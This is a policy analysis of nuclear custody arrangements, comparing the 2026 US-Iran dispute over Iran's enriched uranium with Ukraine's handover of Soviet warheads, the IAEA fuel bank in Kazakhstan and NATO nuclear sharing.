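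By May, Iran and the United States were arguing over the conditions for returning Iran's enriched uranium. According to AFP's *Iran laid out counterproposal to US over enriched uranium* (2026), which cites the Wall Street Journal, Iran offered to dilute some of the uranium and send the rest to a third country. It wanted a guarantee that it would get the uranium back if the talks failed or Washington later quit the agreement. Iran had good reason to ask for this, since the United States had quit an earlier nuclear deal in 2018. But the United States would have had to accept the return of near-weapons-grade uranium to Iran just when relations had broken down. By contrast, the uranium that Iran could have reclaimed from Turkey in 2010 would have needed much more enrichment before it could be used in a weapon.

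Trump called Iran's whole reply "totally unacceptable" without saying which terms he meant. It isn't certain that Iran made the offer. The Iranian news agency Tasnim called the report untrue, according to NDTV's *Iran Made A '3rd Country' Offer On Uranium Stockpile To US*.

*US releases official agreement with Iran* (Treene, Liptak and Salem) gives the full text of the memorandum that the two governments agreed in June. The memorandum avoided the problem of finding a holder for the uranium, because Iran would, at a minimum, dilute it on site under IAEA supervision. Diluting all of it to 3.67% with natural uranium would produce about 8.8 tonnes of material, which Iran would have to enrich again before it could use it in a weapon. The dilution would follow the same timetable as the end of sanctions, so neither side would have to complete its part first. An American official compared this to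 a dial, with more sanctions relief for better behaviour.

But the two sides still had to negotiate that timetable, and the talks could start only once they had begun to carry out other promises, including ending the fighting, lifting the American naval blockade, letting ships through the Strait of Hormuz and releasing frozen Iranian money. According to Grenada Chronicle's *US-Iran Memorandum of Understanding expires* (2026), a reprint of an Al Jazeera explainer, the vague clause on shipping was a major cause of the breakdown. Iran attacked several ships that had not followed its approved route, and the United States resumed its strikes. Arab News' *Pakistan-brokered deadline for US-Iran peace deal expires with talks stalled* reports that each side accused the other of violations and that the 60 days for talks ran out on 17 August. The memorandum collapsed before anyone could dilute any uranium,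 so it is poor evidence about whether the dilution plan would have worked.

In September Iran offered to dilute the uranium and then transfer it to a third party, according to unnamed sources in The National's *Iran offers uranium compromise as part of plan to break US deadlock* (2026). The main obstacle was again the order of steps. Iran wanted the United States to stop its attacks, lift the blockade and release the money before Iran fully reopened the strait, while the United States wanted the strait open first. One source said that Iran's leaders no longer considered American promises enough.

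In principle, the United States could have lifted its blockade and Iran could have reopened the strait a little at a time, since either side could quickly have reversed its first steps. They didn't, which suggests that fear of being cheated was only part of the problem and that they were also holding out for better terms.

A draft framework in late October again proposed sending the uranium to an agreed third country or reducing its enrichment (The New Indian Express, *Iran-US draft proposes uranium transfer, Hormuz reopening within 7 days*, 2026). Less than two weeks later, Iran's security chief, Mohsen Rezaei, said that Iran would not remove "a single atom" of enriched material (RFE/RL, *Iranian Security Chief Insists Enriched Uranium Won't Leave Country*, 2026). The evidence for the refusal is stronger than the evidence for the offers, because Rezaei spoke on the record and the reports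 of Iranian offers mostly rely on unnamed sources. The refusal could also be a public commitment of the kind Schelling described, made to get better terms.

Any holder would also need to know how much uranium to expect. According to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*, the IAEA said in a report of 13 November that inspectors could not verify the uranium's location or condition. If Iran delivered 400 kilograms and said that the bombing had destroyed the rest, the missing 41 kilograms would contain about 25 kilograms of uranium-235, enough for roughly one weapon.

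Iran has reasons to keep inspectors out even if it is hiding nothing. The same report notes that military action had followed IAEA findings twice in 18 months. The United States had also offered $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work, which Iran said might tempt inspectors to spy. Coe and Vaynman describe a very similar fear, but in Iran's case the attacks had already happened.

By 5 December there was still no deal. Vice President Vance had met officials from Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, who were passing messages to Iran, according to Anews' *Vance meets UAE and Qatari officials as Iran diplomatic contacts continue* (2026). But that week Trump said the United States no longer needed an agreement. In November his secretary of state, Marco Rubio, had called the economic campaign against Iran "devastating". Like Dulles in 1955, the administration seemed to think that waiting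 would hurt the other side more.

### Ukraine's warheads

When the Soviet Union broke up in December 1991, Ukraine had about 1,900 long-range nuclear warheads and at least 2,500 shorter-range ones on its territory, the third-largest arsenal in the world. Ukraine could not fire the missiles because the military command in Moscow controlled the codes. Under an agreement that month, the Russian president could order the use of the weapons only with the consent of the leaders of Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan, but none of the three had a technical means of enforcing this. From 1992, most of the troops around the missiles answered to Kyiv while Moscow kept the codes, so for about two years Russia and Ukraine had a kind of unplanned joint custody.

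Analysts disagreed about whether Ukraine would have needed months or years to gain control of the weapons. It had factories that built long-range missiles, but it lacked a complete industry for making and maintaining warheads.

Ukraine had sent the shorter-range weapons to Russia by May 1992. It had stopped the shipments in March because it could not confirm that Russia was dismantling the warheads, and resumed them after Russia agreed to let Ukrainians observe. In January 1994 the Ukrainian, Russian and American presidents agreed on an exchange for the long-range weapons. Within ten months, Ukraine would send Russia at least 200 warheads, about a tenth of the total, and Russia would send fuel for Ukraine's power stations containing 100 tonnes of low-enriched uranium. The United States advanced Russia $60 million towards the cost and promised Ukraine at least $175 million for dismantling.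 Russia also wrote off some of Ukraine's energy debts. The last warheads had left Ukraine by June 1996.

Ukraine had wanted security guarantees as well. In the Budapest Memorandum of 5 December 1994, Russia, the United States and Britain promised to respect its borders and not to use force against it. They also promised to seek help from the Security Council if anyone attacked or threatened Ukraine with nuclear weapons, but Russia has a veto there. The memorandum calls these promises "assurances", and none of the three countries promised to defend Ukraine.

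In March 2014 Russia seized Crimea and refused to attend the consultations Ukraine requested under the memorandum. In February 2022 it invaded the rest of the country. Russia had delivered the fuel it owed while Ukraine still had warheads to withhold, but it broke a promise it had to keep long after the warheads were gone. Fearon's account of bargaining over sources of power predicts this failure.

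It is harder to say whether Ukraine should have refused. The American political scientist John Mearsheimer argued in 1993 that it should keep the weapons, because it couldn't otherwise deter Russia and no other state would give it a meaningful security guarantee. He was right about the guarantee, but Ukraine did not yet have a usable deterrent. Russia would have had a motive for preventive war while Ukraine was trying to take control of the weapons, and Ukraine depended on Russian gas and needed Western money. Ukraine gave up a chance of becoming a nuclear power, which was worth less than 1,900 working warheads would have been.

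Belarus and Kazakhstan also gave up Soviet warheads and received almost the same assurances as Ukraine on the same day, but Russia has not invaded either of them. Russia's aims in Ukraine must explain much of the difference, since neither the wording of the promises nor the loss of the weapons can. The invasions of Ukraine therefore show that the assurances did not restrain Russia once it wanted to attack, but not that disarmament caused the war.

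### The fuel reserve in Kazakhstan

The IAEA's fuel bank has had much less trouble. It stores up to 90 tonnes of low-enriched uranium, enough to load one large power reactor, at a metal plant in the Kazakh city of Oskemen. A country can buy from it if its normal supplies fail for a reason, such as a political embargo, that is neither technical nor commercial. The bank is meant to give countries one less reason to build enrichment plants, which can also make material for bombs.

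In 2006 the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American organisation, offered $50 million from the investor Warren Buffett for a uranium bank run by the IAEA, on condition that governments gave twice as much. The United States, the European Union, the United Arab Emirates, Kuwait, Norway and Kazakhstan contributed. The IAEA's board approved the bank in December 2010 by 28 votes to none, with six abstentions. The uranium arrived in late 2019, so even this comparatively easy project took 13 years.

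The uranium bank was easier to arrange than custody of weapons, mainly because no country had to give up any strength. The donors paid money, and the agency bought the uranium from French and Kazakh companies and owns it outright. If the bank failed, each donor would lose only its contribution. Some developing countries worried that the bank would become an excuse to deny them their own enrichment plants, but the board said that using it would not require a country to give up the right to have them.

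The 90 tonnes of uranium would be enough for roughly 75 weapons, by the yardstick used for Iran's stockpile, in which 1,200 kilograms is about enough for one. But Kazakhstan has no enrichment plant, so it would need years to make a weapon if it seized the store. Other states would have plenty of time to respond, whereas they would have almost none if the store held finished warheads.

No country is known to have drawn on the bank, but that does not show whether it works. Its existence may discourage suppliers from cutting a country off, or the market may be reliable enough without it. The bank does not help in the most worrying cases, because a buyer must accept IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear material and have no unresolved compliance case before the board. These conditions would exclude Iran today.

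### American bombs in allied countries

The United States has kept nuclear weapons in Europe since 1954. The number peaked at about 7,300 in the early 1970s. Outside analysts have put it at about 100 in recent years, mostly at bases in Belgium, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands and Turkey. American troops guard the bombs. Most of the host countries provide aircraft and pilots to drop them in a war, an arrangement known as nuclear sharing.

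The Jupiter missiles in Italy and Turkey had dual keys, as the Thors in Britain did. Control over bombs on aircraft was looser at first. Members of Congress who toured European bases in late 1960 found armed allied planes on alert with little more than a lone American sentry to stop an unauthorised take-off. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered coded locks for the weapons in Europe. With the locks in place, a host country that seized a bomb could not readily set it off.

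Under NATO's present rules, a nuclear mission needs political approval from the alliance's Nuclear Planning Group and authorisation from the American president. An ally can block a joint mission by refusing to let its pilots fly, but the United States could still use other weapons. If the United States refuses, the ally has no nuclear weapons to use, unless it is Britain or France, which have their own.

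The United States can also take the weapons back when it likes. During the Cuban missile crisis, Kennedy secretly promised the Soviet Union to remove the Jupiters from Turkey, and he did so in 1963 without telling the Turkish government about the bargain. A rival state would be unlikely to accept a custody partner who could do that. The allies accept it because they depend on American protection anyway, and because taking part in the planning gives them more influence than they would have without the bombs.

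The main danger is that a host country stops being friendly. After a failed coup in July 2016, the Turkish government cut the power to Incirlik air base, which is widely believed to hold American nuclear bombs, and arrested the base's Turkish commander. Nobody tried to take the bombs. If someone had, the locks on them would have given the United States some time to respond, but it would still have had to recover its weapons from inside an allied country.

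### Comparing the cases

| Case | Who held the material | Who could take it back | What the depositor received, and when | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran, 2010 | Turkey, under the proposal | Iran, on request | Promise of reactor fuel within a year | Iran deposited nothing |
| Iran, 2015 | Russia, as owner | Nobody | Natural uranium in exchange, and sanctions relief 19 days after the shipment | The United States left the deal in 2018 |
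| Ukraine, 1994–96 | Russia | Nobody | Fuel as the warheads left, and assurances with no end date | Russia broke the assurances in 2014 |
| IAEA fuel bank | The IAEA, in Kazakhstan | No donor, though eligible states can buy | Donors got no direct return | Still open, with no known sales |
| NATO | American troops on allied bases | The United States | Use of allied bases and aircraft throughout | Continues |

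The two completed transfers, from Iran in 2015 and from Ukraine, illustrate the commitment problem. In both, the goods changed hands roughly as agreed, but the longer-term promise failed after one side had already given up its material. The dispute about the 2009–10 swap was initially over who should go first, which escrow could solve, and later over how much the deposit was worth. The present stalemate over Iran's stockpile has several causes: nobody outside Iran knows how much uranium is left, inspections may expose Iran to attack, neither side trusts the other to keep its word, and the United States seems willing to wait.

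The fuel bank and NATO faced none of these obstacles. The bank's donors risked only money, and NATO's members are allies under one dominant power. These are also the only arrangements in the table that have lasted without a serious breach, as we would expect if custody works best where states have the least need for it. But two cases are too few to establish that, and each differs from the failures in many other ways.

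These five cases are a small and far from random sample. If custody deals failed half the time, five cases picked at random would still all succeed, or all fail, one time in 16. This section covers them because they are well known and well documented, which leaves out proposals that governments dropped before anyone wrote them down. The cases also aren't independent, since the United States took part in all of them and its exit from the 2015 deal made Iran more demanding in 2026.

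Iran shipped out its uranium before it got sanctions relief, and Ukraine gave up its warheads partly in return for a promise. These cases refute the claim that states never give up nuclear material in exchange for promised benefits. But neither country handed over a weapon it could already use. None of the cases involves two rivals of similar strength putting working weapons where neither could use them alone, which is the arrangement custody planners most want to know about.
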